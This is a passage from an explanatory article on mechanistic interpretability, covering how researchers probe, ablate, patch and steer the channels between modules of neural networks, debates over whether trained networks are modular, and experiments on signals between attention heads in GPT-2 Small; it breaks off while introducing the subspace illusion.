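# Intervening on the channels between modules of AI systems

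## Modules, channels and ways to intervene

Many AI systems consist of parts that pass information to one another. The layers of a language model pass long lists of numbers, a robot may combine a program that plans with one that moves the arm, and several language models can share a task by exchanging text. Intervening on a channel means changing the information that passes between two parts while the system runs, without changing the parts themselves. Researchers do this to learn how a system produces its output, and sometimes to change the output without retraining. Most of the methods come from mechanistic interpretability, which explains the behaviour of neural networks through their internal computations.

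### Inside a transformer

A neural network is a long calculation on lists of numbers. A typical step multiplies the incoming numbers by values called weights, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function, such as replacing every negative result with zero. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights in small steps to improve the outputs. An activation is the list of numbers that the network computes at one point while processing one input. After training, the weights stay fixed while the activations differ from input to input, so an experimenter can overwrite an activation in one run without changing the network for the next.

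Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running list of numbers, a vector, for each token position. This vector is the residual stream. It starts as a numerical code for the token, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. A layer has an attention stage, which moves information between positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the effect of layer $\ell$ on the stream $h$ as

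$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

Both stages only add to the stream, so apart from some rescaling, the stream at any depth is the original token code plus everything earlier stages added.

The attention stage consists of attention heads that run in parallel. At each position, a head computes a query and compares it with a key from every position it can reach. The closer the match, the higher the weight that position gets. Each position also has a second vector, the value. The head multiplies each value by its position's weight, adds up the results, and writes the sum into the stream at the query's position.

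*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced the description of the residual stream as a communication channel. The stream does no processing of its own, and all layers communicate through it. It may have tens of thousands of dimensions in a large model, while a single attention head often works with 64 or 128, so two heads can write to separate subspaces (sets of directions within the vector) without disturbing each other. Space is still limited, because halfway through a 50-layer model, Elhage and colleagues count about 100 neurons in the earlier layers for every dimension of the stream. Each message shares the stream with many others, which makes it harder to change just one.

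### Modules and channels

A module is a part of a system that does a distinguishable job and exchanges less information with other parts than it processes internally. A channel is whatever carries information from one module, the sender, to another, the receiver. The channel can be a direction in the residual stream, a token position, a routing decision, a whole vector or a text message.

The definition of a module is comparative, and researchers have no agreed way to measure modularity. Counting connections measures what *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) calls structural modularity, where groups of units have denser links inside the group than outside. The relevant property here is functional modularity, which is how independent and specialised the parts are in what they do. Densely wired parts can still be functionally modular, because a connection that always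 carries the same value conveys no information.

Designers build some modules into a system deliberately. *Modular Deep Learning* (Pfeiffer, Ruder and colleagues, 2023) describes the choices they make: what each module computes, which modules receive a given input (routing), how to combine their outputs (aggregation), and how to train the whole system. The design shows where the channels are, but not what a trained network sends through them.

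Ordinary training may also produce modules that no one designed. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) cites image networks that learned to recognise both faces and objects and split into a subnetwork for each. But Pfeiffer and colleagues report work in which networks did not tend to reuse a subnetwork for similar sub-tasks, or to combine it with others for more complex ones. Researchers still dispute why such modules form. *Pre-carved Niches* (2026) tracked them through the earliest steps of training and found that they departed from their starting arrangement only in domains where the network was learning.

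The boundaries between modules can depend on the researcher. *Discovering Decoupled Functional Modules in Large Language Models* (2026) sorts the neurons of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open language model, into groups, and the experimenter chooses how many. Using 10 groups gives one module for writing, while using 20 gives separate modules for creative, formal and professional writing. A channel between creative and formal writing exists only with 20 groups, so any claim about channels in such models depends on how the neurons were grouped.

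### Four operations on a channel

A small network from *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (He and Wu, 2026) is a convenient running example. One module stores who holds each object, and another stores where each person is. If Jeff holds the football and is in the room, neither module alone can answer "Where is the football?", so information has to pass from the first to the second.

An experimenter can begin by reading the message with a probe, a small model trained to recover a property from an activation. The experimenter records the message on many inputs, labels each with the true holder and fits a simple classifier, usually a weighted sum. If the classifier correctly predicts the holder on new inputs, the message contains that information. Failure is less conclusive, because the holder may be present in a form the probe cannot extract. A very flexible probe can also succeed by fitting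 chance patterns, so Barez and colleagues recommend training a second probe on random labels and subtracting its accuracy from the real probe's.

A probe's success doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe finds, which Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, counts as a main limitation of the method. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a 12-layer vision transformer that counts black shapes on a grid. In the middle layers, replacing the activations at the shapes' positions with those from an image with a different count flipped the answer from one to two. In the final layers, the same replacement no longer changed the answer, even though probes recovered the count from those positions with more than 90% accuracy, much better than in the middle layers. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, similarly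 found that the internal features best aligned with a probe that separates true from false statements need not be the ones that drive the model's behaviour.

In ablation, the experimenter instead removes the signal, by overwriting the message with zeros or with its average over many inputs, and records what the system can no longer do. When He and Wu zeroed every incoming message in four trained networks, accuracy fell by 69 to 78 percentage points on questions that need both stores, and by at most 2.3 on questions that need only one. So the networks depend on the channel mainly for questions that need both stores, as expected. Ablation doesn't show what the message contained, because the network would fail in the same way whether the message had named Jeff or had already contained the word "room".

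An ablation that changes nothing is weak evidence that a channel is unused. If a third module also stores who holds the football, cutting either channel leaves the answer intact. Trained transformers contain such backups. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes heads that become active when an experimenter disables the usual ones, and cites a case where the replacement compensated for about 70% of the lost contribution. Ablating with zeros also gives the network values it may never have received in training.

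A transplant avoids that problem by inserting a signal the network produced. The experimenter runs the network on a donor input, in which Bill holds the football, and saves the message. The experimenter then runs the network on the recipient input, replaces the message at the same point with the saved one, and lets the rest of the calculation proceed as usual. If Bill is in the hospital and the answer changes from "room" to "hospital", then the message carried whatever distinguishes the two inputs. Researchers mostly call this activation patching, but Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that the term covers several different interventions, and they prefer "interchange intervention" for this one.

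The choice of donor determines what a transplant can detect. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the original sentence is "The Colosseum is in". Transplanting from a sentence about the Louvre locates the part of the model that handles the landmark, while transplanting from the same sentence in Italian locates the part that handles the language. Some donors also leave the result ambiguous. If Bill is in the hospital in both inputs, the answer "hospital" is consistent with a message that names either Bill or the hospital. He and Wu remove this ambiguity by using donors for which the two explanations predict different answers.

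The direction of the transplant also matters. Putting a message from an intact run into a broken one tests whether the message is sufficient to restore the answer, while putting a message from a broken run into an intact one tests whether it is necessary. Suppose the broken input lacks both the holder and the holder's location. Restoring the message alone does not restore the answer, because the receiver still has no location to retrieve, but breaking the message in the intact run destroys the answer. An experimenter who ran only the restoring test would wrongly conclude that the channel does not matter. A refinement called path patching delivers the transplanted signal to only one chosen receiver, so it tests a single link rather than everything downstream of the sender.

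The last operation, steering, needs no donor at the moment of use. The experimenter averages the messages from many inputs where Bill is the holder, subtracts the average for Jeff, and obtains a direction $v$. Adding a multiple of it to a message $h$,

$$\tilde h = h + \alpha v,$$

should push the answer towards Bill's location, with $\alpha$ setting the strength. When steering works it shows that the direction can influence the output, and it is cheap enough to use as a control method. It does not show that the network normally relies on that direction. Barez and colleagues warn that a push may act on several features at once or through routes the network does not otherwise use, and that a direction found on one task may fail on another.

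### Content and routing

All the changes so far altered the content of a message. An experimenter can also leave the content alone and change which module receives it. If the message naming Jeff went to a module that stores people's ages, the output would be a number. Attention heads keep the two apart in their arithmetic. A head adds to position $t$ the vector

$$\sum_{t'} A_{t,t'}\, W_O W_V\, x_{t'},$$

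where $x_{t'}$ is the residual stream at position $t'$. The attention weights $A$ settle which positions the head reads from, and the matrices $W_O W_V$ settle what it moves, so that, as Elhage and colleagues stress, one can study either separately. In a whole network they do interact. A changed message can alter the query of a later head, and an edit to content upstream becomes an edit to routing downstream.

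### Measuring leverage

A channel's leverage is how large, specific and predictable the effects of changing it are, compared with a change of the same size elsewhere. Experimenters can measure four parts of it: how large the effect is compared with that of a random change of equal size, how well the effect stays confined to the intended behaviour, how often they can predict the result, and how much of the activation they had to alter.

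Random changes are a necessary baseline because they can have effects of their own, though these are sometimes negligible. In *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026), a direction for explaining by analogy raised the score of Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT from about 3.22 to 3.94, while random vectors of the same length left it at 3.22. But in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a random direction lowered the share of outputs in a category labelled SOCIAL by 6.6 percentage points. Relative to that random direction, adding the chosen direction raised the share by 23.7 points and subtracting it lowered the share by 17.8 points.

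A made-up version of the football network shows how the four measures work. Its message has four numbers. The receiver takes the first as the score for "room" and the second as the score for "hospital", and outputs the place with the higher score. Nothing reads the third number. The answer is a full sentence if the fourth number is positive and a single word if it is negative. The recipient's message is (2, 0, 1, 1), the donor's is (0, 2, 1, −1), and the steering direction is $v$ = (−2, 2, 0, 0).

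| Operation | Message received | Room | Hospital | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 0, 1, 1) | 2 | 0 | room |
| Ablation with zeros | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | tie |
| Transplant of the first two numbers | (0, 2, 1, 1) | 0 | 2 | hospital |
| Steering, α = 0.25 | (1.5, 0.5, 1, 1) | 1.5 | 0.5 | room |
| Steering, α = 0.75 | (0.5, 1.5, 1, 1) | 0.5 | 1.5 | hospital |

The transplant moves the margin of "hospital" over "room" from −2 to +2, an effect of 4. The change has length √8, or about 2.83. In a message of n numbers, a change of that length in a random direction has a typical (root-mean-square) effect of 4/√n. Here n is 4, so the typical effect is 2, and about one random change in five would flip the answer. In a message of 1,024 numbers, the typical effect is only 0.125. The same transplant then has 32 times the effect of a typical random change instead of twice, although nothing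 about the transplant has improved. Having a larger effect than a random change is therefore an easy test to pass in a wide activation. A comparison with an equally deliberate change elsewhere in the network is more informative.

Barez and colleagues measure specificity by dividing the effect on the target behaviour by the sum of the effects on the target and on a set of control behaviours. Transplanting the first two numbers does not change the form of the answer, so the score is 4/(4 + 0) = 1. Transplanting the whole message also shifts the fourth number by 2, which lowers the score to 4/(4 + 2), or 0.67. The score depends on which control behaviours the experimenter thought to include.

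The effect of steering is perfectly predictable in this example because the margin is −2 + 4α, so the answer must flip at α = 0.5. With a trained receiver, the experimenter writes down the expected answer for each of, for example, 100 pairs of inputs and counts how many match. Getting 90 matches would be impressive if only 2 of the expected answers appeared without the intervention, but much less impressive if 60 did.

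The amount an intervention alters depends on both how many numbers it changes and how large the change is. The transplant replaces only two of the four numbers, but the change is longer than the original message, whose length is √6, or about 2.45. In a residual stream, one should count directions rather than numbers, because the individual coordinates have no special meaning there. Rotating the stream, along with all the matrices that read and write it, would spread the same edit over every number without changing what the network does. A pure routing change alters no numbers in the message, so its extent is the number of deliveries it redirects.

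## Why the links between modules might be the best place to intervene

Channels would be the best place to intervene if changes there had more effect than equally deliberate changes elsewhere. Thane Ruthenis (2022) argues that they should, because of what any two specialised parts need in order to cooperate. The argument appears in *Internal Interfaces Are a High-Priority Interpretability Target*, a post on the online forum LessWrong that calls the channel between two modules an interface and reports no experiments. It assumes that trained networks contain modules, and it works best if only a limited number of channels connect them. Researchers disagree about whether trained networks meet either condition.

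### How a shared format arises

Ruthenis imagines a Customer who can supply many packages of resources and an Artist who can make many sculptures. The Customer wants one particular sculpture, and the Artist needs particular resources to make it. So the Customer has to send a message that specifies which sculpture it wants, and the Artist has to reply with a message that specifies which package it needs. Each also needs an interpreter, a rule that turns an incoming message into an action.

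If there are only a few sculptures and packages, the two can agree on a numbered list of each and exchange numbers. The numbering has to stay fixed, because "1" is useless if it means a horse today and a fountain tomorrow. When there are too many sculptures for a list to be practical, the Customer can describe the parts of a sculpture instead, by specifying the number of people and each person's expression and height. The entry for the first person's expression must also mean the same thing in every order. The messages then follow a data format, and anyone who knows it can read them all.

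Ruthenis expects cooperating modules in a trained network to develop formats for the same reason, and draws two conclusions. One is that studying formats is efficient, because someone who learns a format can read every message written in it. If an order has five entries with ten options each, there are 100,000 possible orders but only 50 options to decode. Ruthenis compares this to reading programs in an unfamiliar programming language. Learning the language may take as much work as decoding one program from scratch, but the other programs are then easy to read.

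Ruthenis also expects changes to a channel to have predictable results and minimal side effects, because the channel exists to carry information from one component to another. By contrast, changing a network's weights often has unexpected side effects, and a feature may cause only part of the effect that researchers attribute to it.

Consistency alone doesn't guarantee either benefit. A perfectly consistent code can still be very hard for people to decode. And if a channel has several receivers, changing a message to affect one of them can also affect the others. For example, if an accountant prices the job from the same order that the Artist reads, changing the order to get a different sculpture also changes the bill.

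### The channels Ruthenis expects

Ruthenis expects a capable AI to contain a world model (a store of concepts about the world), a set of shards (rules of thumb that become active in particular contexts) and a general-purpose planner. These parts would need seven channels:

| Sender | Receiver | What the channel carries |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Shards | The context that activates each shard |
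| Shards | A mechanism that resolves conflicts between them | How strongly each shard favours its action |
| Conflict mechanism | Planner | A summary of what the shards favour |
| World model | Planner | Knowledge to plan with |
| Planner | World model | New concepts and rules of thumb |
| Planner | Planner | Earlier thoughts that a long plan depends on |
| Outside world | Shards and planner | The world model itself, seen as an interface |

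The first channel would be the least efficient to study. Ruthenis expects each shard to read the world model in its own way, so decoding one format would not help with the next. To Ruthenis, the most promising channels seem to be the last one in the table and the planner's write access to the world model. If the whole world model is an interface, all its concepts should have a consistent format, and being able to edit them might even solve the alignment problem, the problem of making an AI pursue the goals its designers intend.

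Ruthenis derives this list from a theory of capable agents, without having observed the channels in a trained network. Designers can also build in such a boundary. Ruthenis cites an early system that trained a world model first and then a much simpler controller on top of it.

### Whether working systems need clear boundaries

Ruthenis starts from the claim that machine-learning models, like all software, must consist of specialised modules. A commenter who had spent five years reading the source code of InnoDB, part of the MySQL database, replied that large working software can lack clear boundaries. The commenter's example was a function of more than 1,500 lines that refers to hundreds of variables and runs in almost every database query. Twenty years of optimisation had produced it, because the easiest way to make a change is usually to reuse whatever variable is at hand. The commenter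 expected training to work similarly, with a neuron connecting directly to any other neuron that provides useful information.

Another commenter answered that the function is a small part of the whole program, which suggests the program is modular at a larger scale. Comments in the code also divide the function into five phases, and its conditions combine perhaps four to eight of the hundreds of available variables. The commenter conceded that nobody has a good definition of the natural parts of a program.

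The answer makes a reasonable case that the function has parts, but a weaker case that it can be edited easily. Phases that share hundreds of variables have a very wide channel between them, and changing one variable could affect several later phases. Ruthenis's argument requires narrow channels between the parts as well as recognisable parts.

Another comment describes interfaces as one kind of abstraction among several. A network is a graph of small computations. An experimenter can group these, ignore how each group produces its outputs, and keep only what passes between groups. This gives a simpler graph, but other simplifications may be just as useful. The groups can be large or small, and one large channel may consist of several smaller ones. The commenter also pointed out that a narrow channel is not necessarily understandable. People understand a description when it uses human concepts,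 and nobody has shown that the narrowest channels carry such concepts.

### Measuring modularity in trained networks

One way to look for modules is to treat neurons as points in a graph and weights as links of different strengths. Daniel Filan and colleagues (2020), in *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular*, divided networks into $k$ groups by spectral clustering. The method uses the eigenvectors of a matrix built from the links to place strongly connected neurons near each other, and then sorts nearby neurons into groups. They scored the result by its normalised cut:

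$$\text{n-cut} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{\text{total strength of links leaving group } i}{\text{total strength of all links of neurons in group } i}$$

A low score means few strong links cross between groups. After pruning, which removes weak weights, the trained networks divided more cleanly than networks with the same weights in shuffled positions, so pruning alone doesn't explain the result. *Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Casper et al., 2022) extended this work to large image classifiers and found that they were often highly clusterable, with groups that specialised in subtasks.

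Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, reached a much less favourable conclusion. They adapted the same clustering method and measured the share of squared weight that stays inside the modules of a weight matrix $W$:

$$C = \frac{\sum_{i,j \text{ in the same module}} W_{ij}^2}{\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}^2}$$

A random division into $k$ equal modules scores about $1/k$. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the best division into two modules scored 0.6, compared with 0.5 by chance. Pythia-70m, a small language model, scored 0.60 with two modules but only 0.24 with four, below the chance level of 0.25.

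The two results are compatible. Filan and colleagues compared pruned networks with shuffled ones, and a network can be more modular than chance while its parts remain too entangled to study separately. The interface argument depends on parts that can be studied separately, which ordinary training did not produce in these models.

Golechha and colleagues then trained networks to be more divisible. They assigned neurons to modules arbitrarily in advance and minimised

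$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} - \lambda C,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual prediction error and $\lambda$ sets how much modularity counts. After two passes through the training data, Pythia-70m scored 0.98 with two modules and 0.97 with four. The CIFAR-10 network's circuits, meaning the connections needed to recognise each type of object, also became smaller. On average, circuits in the ordinary network had 61% more parameters. The penalty applied to only 0.37% of that network's parameters, so the network must have reorganised its circuits more widely.

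But the modules did not specialise more than arbitrary groups of neurons in an ordinary network. When Golechha and colleagues trained modular and ordinary versions of Google's language model Gemma on chemistry questions, neither had groups of neurons that specialised in particular kinds of question, and the modular version performed worse. Cutting the links between groups of neurons evidently doesn't give each group a distinguishable function.

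Looking at individual neurons may also be the wrong way to find modules. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) searched for modules among neurons, then among directions after a rotation, and finally after a more general reversible transformation. They tested recurrent networks, which process inputs step by step, on pairs of tasks. The tasks included responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus and reporting which of two stimuli was stronger. They scored how far removing one module damaged its own task while sparing the other task. In networks with the smooth activation function tanh, the score was 0.00 for groups of neurons, 0.37 after a rotation and 0.47 after the general transformation. Networks with a different activation function already scored 0.59 for groups of neurons.

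Saha and colleagues also found separate subspaces for content and style in image models, and for grammar and meaning in language models. In Swin-Base, an image model, an image's nearest neighbours in the style subspace shared its style 16 times as often as its nearest neighbours in the content subspace did. Dividing up the neurons instead gave a ratio of only 1.1. But the main evidence for these larger models comes from comparing activations rather than removing subspaces and measuring behaviour, so it doesn't show that the models use the subspaces separately.

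### Modules with separate effects

The strongest evidence for modules in large language models comes from ablation. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* covers six models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters, and 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning. For each task, the researchers found the 0.1% of MLP neurons with the largest estimated effect on the answer. These sets overlapped by 12.9% on average for tasks in the same domain and by 3.0% for tasks in different domains. The researchers then replaced those neurons' activations with values from a version of the problem with a different answer. Accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points on other tasks in the same domain and by 2.5 points on tasks in other domains.

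In GPT-2, a much weaker model, language was separate from everything else, but the kinds of reasoning were not separate from each other. In the larger models, language neurons appeared from the early layers onwards, while reasoning neurons were mostly in the middle and late layers. The researchers suggest that the language neurons turn text into a representation that the reasoning neurons can use. That representation would be a channel, but the experiments identified only the neurons on either side of it and did not test what it carries.

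Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable But Not Detachable*, found less modularity in three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. They compared each neuron's average activity across four groups of school subjects, such as biomedicine and the humanities. None of the 939,008 neurons had more than 60% of its activity in one group, even though a probe could identify the group with over 85% accuracy. When they compared English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code instead, 0.65% to 1.14% of neurons passed the same threshold.

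Armstrong and colleagues then silenced the 2% of neurons most selective for each language or for code. On average, this raised prediction error on the matching text by 1.82 to 3.37 nats more than silencing random neurons did, so the typical probability of the correct next token was 6 to 29 times lower. Error on the other kinds of text hardly changed. They conclude that modules form only where the training data already consists of distinct kinds of tokens.

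That conclusion is hard to reconcile with separate modules for social and physical reasoning, since both sets of problems are in ordinary English. Different methods may explain part of the discrepancy. Armstrong and colleagues selected neurons by how active they were, while the larger study selected them by their effect on answers. The models also differed in size, and a school subject can combine several kinds of reasoning.

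Even a clear module may do more than its label suggests. Silencing the code neurons lowered accuracy on mathematical word problems by 16 to 24 percentage points more than silencing random neurons. An experimenter who tested only language and code would have missed this side effect.

### Few channels or many open routes

Even a clearly modular network would be hard to edit at its channels if it had thousands of them. John Wentworth's *Scarce Channels and Abstraction Coupling* (2023) gives a reason to expect few, though he presents it as an intuitive story. He contrasts twelve people sharing a small house, who can't avoid knowing what the others are doing, with a few hundred fur trappers spread over half of Montana. The trappers are separate by default, and getting a message to anyone takes a lot of effort.

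Wentworth hypothesizes that an untrained network discards almost all information, so training has to adjust every step along a path before a message can cross it. If so, channels should form only where they improve the output, and should carry as little as possible. This would strengthen Ruthenis's argument, because each channel would contain little besides the message an experimenter wants to change. Wentworth notes an exception when two channels depend on the same parameters, since training one may then also create the other.

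The researcher Erik Jenner objected that an untrained network does not have to lose information. Multiplying by a random square matrix is almost always reversible. If the activation functions are also reversible and no layer is narrower than the input, the output is enough to reconstruct the input exactly. Jenner suggested that the information is present but hard for later layers to use, and Wentworth agreed that this was probably right. The researcher Lucius Bushnaq questioned the long paths, since a transformer can bring any two inputs together by changing just two parameters.

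A commenter called MadHatter argued that in an untrained transformer, a small change at one point slightly alters everything downstream, because the attention weights are nearly uniform and each head passes on an average of all the positions it can reach. MadHatter compared the residual streams of the trained GPT-2 and an untrained network of the same size. The estimated mutual information, which measures how much one stream reveals about the other, was about 142 before the first layer and 98 after the last. These values seemed high for a network that discards nearly everything, but the estimates fell as the sample grew, and MadHatter could not rule out that they were an artefact of the method.

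Wentworth proposed looking at the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which show how much the network's activity varies along each independent direction. If 100 numbers with a variance of 1 all rise and fall together, one eigenvalue is 100 and the rest are zero. If they vary independently, all 100 eigenvalues are 1. Wentworth thinks a few large eigenvalues mean that a few channels reach almost everything, while many medium-sized ones usually mean many overlapping channels and few separate modules.

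MadHatter found a few large eigenvalues in the residual stream, but thought that every channel was open and the signals merely tended to point in similar directions. Wentworth replied that channels with highly correlated signals carry almost the same information and so count as one. MadHatter then measured how the last residual stream responds to small changes in the first. Changes in many directions had almost no effect, but changes in many others had effects not far below the largest. This fits neither a handful of channels nor a network where every direction matters equally.

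If a direction carries one message, changing it should have a specific effect, but if many messages share it, the change may have a large effect and disturb many behaviours at once. Eigenvalues aren't enough to tell which interpretation is right, because a message that varies very little can still matter if the receiver amplifies it. The dispute is also mainly about untrained networks, while interventions usually target trained ones. MadHatter thought the description of few channels fitted trained transformers better.

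### Predictions to test

The interface argument and the supporting case for scarce channels lead to six predictions:

1. A message keeps its meaning across inputs. Transplanting it into an unrelated input should produce the answer that the message implies there. Failure on all but nearly identical inputs would count against a shared format.
2. A format learned from some messages explains others. An experimenter should be able to predict the effect of a new combination of familiar parts. If every message needs separate decoding, the claim of cost-efficiency fails.
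3. Changing a channel has fewer side effects than changing the sender or receiver enough to produce the same intended effect. The test needs control behaviours that the experimenter did not choose to suit the channel.
4. A change at a channel has a larger effect than an equally deliberate change of the same size elsewhere.
5. A small part of the activation is sufficient. If an experimenter has to replace most of it, the channel is too wide to support the case for scarce channels.
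6. Leverage is greater where modules are more separate. If channels in highly entangled networks work equally well, the boundary between modules does not explain their leverage.

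## Signals between attention heads in GPT-2

GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI released in 2019, is tiny by current standards, but researchers understand its internal workings unusually well. It has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) used the model to test whether pairs of heads communicate through narrow channels. They looked for the channels in the model's weights, then altered the signals passing through them and measured how the model's behaviour changed.

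### How one head passes a signal to another

The residual stream of GPT-2 Small has 768 dimensions, and each head reads from and writes to at most 64 of them. A signal passes from one head to a later one if the directions the first writes to overlap with those the second reads from.

A receiver reads the stream separately for its queries, keys and values, so a signal can influence it in three ways. In query composition, the signal changes what the receiver looks for. In key composition, it changes which positions match a later query. In value composition, it changes the content the receiver moves.

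Merullo and colleagues took their examples from a circuit that Kevin Wang and colleagues had traced in 2022. The task is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, because John is already the giver. The circuit works in three steps:

1. Duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has occurred before. Inhibition heads receive this information through their values.
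2. The inhibition heads write a signal at the last position, which mover heads receive through their queries.
3. The signal steers the mover heads' attention away from "John" and towards "Mary", and they copy the name they attend to into the output.

Induction heads, which continue repeated patterns, are an example of key composition. After "A B … A", an induction head attends to B. It finds B because an earlier head has marked each position with the token before it, and the induction head reads those marks through its keys.

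Researchers number heads by layer and position, counting from zero, so head 8.10 is head 10 in layer 8. The inhibition heads are 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, and the mover head that Merullo and colleagues studied is 9.9.

### Finding a channel in the weights

Elhage and colleagues had proposed a composition score for how strongly two heads are connected:

$$\mathrm{CS}(W_1, W_2) = \frac{\lVert W_1 W_2 \rVert_F}{\lVert W_1 \rVert_F \, \lVert W_2 \rVert_F}$$

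The norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. $W_1$ is the sender's combined value and output matrix, and $W_2$ is the receiver's matrix for the kind of composition in question. Activations are row vectors here, so $W_1$ acts first.

The simplest case is a sender that responds to one direction $u$ and writes one direction $a$, with a receiver that reads one direction $d$ and responds along $q$. Then $W_1 = u a^\top$ and $W_2 = d q^\top$, and their product is $(a \cdot d)\, u q^\top$. The lengths of $u$ and $q$ cancel, which leaves

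$$\mathrm{CS} = \frac{|a \cdot d|}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert d \rVert} = |\cos\theta|,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the writing and the reading direction. If the sender writes along (3, 4) and the receiver reads along (1, 0), the score is 0.6. It is 1 if the two directions are parallel and 0 if they are perpendicular.

Real heads have many directions. Singular value decomposition splits a head's matrix into 64 components, each of which reads one direction, writes one direction and has a strength called its singular value. If $s_i$ and $t_j$ are the strengths of the sender's and receiver's components, and $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle between writing direction $i$ and reading direction $j$, the score for the whole matrices is

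$$\mathrm{CS}^2 = \frac{\sum_{i,j} s_i^2\, t_j^2 \cos^2\theta_{ij}}{\sum_i s_i^2 \, \sum_j t_j^2}.$$

This is a weighted average over 64 × 64 = 4,096 pairs of directions, so one perfect match barely affects it. If all the strengths are equal and the directions are random, the score is about 0.036. If one writing direction then matches one reading direction exactly, the score rises only to about 0.039. But the matching component alone scores 0.125, more than three times as much as a typical component.

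The score also gives most weight to the strongest components, which need not be the ones that carry the signal, as *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) points out.

Merullo and colleagues encountered this noise when heads known to interact did not reliably score higher than random pairs. After they decomposed the sender, single components stood out. Component 2 of head 8.6, written 8.6.2, scored five standard deviations above the average for that head's components. The other inhibition heads also had one dominant component each, and duplicate-token head 3.0 had two. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) found similar concentration in the running model. A few of the 64 components accounted for almost the whole attention score of heads such as 8.6 and 9.9, even though the matrices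 themselves use many more.

For key composition, no component stood out as such a channel between head 4.11, which marks each position with the previous token, and induction head 5.5. This may be because the inhibition signal only has to distinguish two names, while an induction head has to match one token out of tens of thousands, which probably takes many directions.

The results of Yamagiwa and colleagues fit this explanation. They compared the full 64-dimensional subspaces of pairs of heads, ignoring the strengths of the components, and found that head 4.11 overlapped strongly with induction heads through their keys. So the connection seems to exist, but it is too wide to appear as a single component, which makes it a worse target for a small edit.

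### Changing which name the model avoids

A match between weights doesn't show that the model uses the channel. To test whether it does, Merullo and colleagues defined an inhibition score as the mover head's attention to the correct name minus its attention to the first mention of the repeated name. The score is 1 when all attention goes to "Mary" and −1 when it all goes to "John".

Removing the best-matching component from one inhibition head generally lowered this score by 7 to 14%, though removing it from head 7.3 alone had little effect. These drops are modest, but each comes from removing one of 64 components in one of four heads that send similar signals. Keeping only the best-matching component in each inhibition head lowered the average score from 0.7 to 0.3, while keeping only the strongest component in each lowered it to 0.04. How well a component matches the receiver evidently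 matters much more than how strong it is.

The researchers then replaced a head's whole output with a multiple of one component's writing direction. They used 200 sentences, half with the correct name first and half with the repeated name first. Moving the output of head 8.10 one way along component 8.10.1 made the mover head avoid the first name, and moving it the other way made it avoid the second, regardless of which name it should have avoided. Random heads and components outside the channel did not have this effect.

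So the signal specifies a position in the sentence rather than a name. The replacement needs only one number and discards everything the head had read from the sentence, so its effect can't depend on the names. This is good evidence for a shared format, at least for sentences with two names.

A high composition score does not guarantee this degree of control. Of all components in earlier layers, 8.3.0 had the highest score with the queries of mover head 9.9. Head 8.3 seems to pick out words that could come next. For example, it attends more to "pork" after "eat" than after "drink". Adding a large multiple of the component raised the mover head's attention to the words head 8.3 had picked out, but only from 9% to 12% on average, and the effect varied between examples.

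### Recalling an item from a list

Merullo and colleagues next tested the channel on longer lists. Each prompt named 3 to 20 objects to buy, then repeated all but one in a different order, and the model had to supply the missing one. GPT-2 Small did much worse as the lists grew, and it tended to choose the last object whether or not that was correct.

Scaling one component could direct the mover head to the first or last object, but not reliably to those in between. The researchers therefore varied three components together, one each from heads 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. They tried values from −100 to 100 in steps of 10 for each, and recorded which object the mover head attended to most. Each position in the list had its own region of this three-dimensional space. With about nine or ten objects, the regions became small and began to break up, which may partly explain why the model fails on longer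 lists.

Setting the three components to the region for the correct object often raised accuracy by over 20%. Accuracy rose from 64% to 86% with three objects. With eight, it reached about 51%, roughly the unmodified model's accuracy with four.

But the experimenter has to know where the correct answer is to choose the region. The experiment therefore shows that the channel can control which item the model retrieves, not that the edited model is better at working out which item is missing. Even when given the right position, the model failed on about one in seven lists of three objects and about half the lists of eight.

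### The subspace illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, had raised an objection that applies to any experiment of this kind. Changing an activation along one direction can produce the expected output even if the network doesn't normally use that direction. They call this an interpretability illusion.

Their example is a network with three hidden units. For an input $x$, the units have the values $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The network therefore copies its input through the third unit. The first unit is disconnected because the output does not depend on it. The second is dormant, meaning that it is always zero but would affect the output if it changed.

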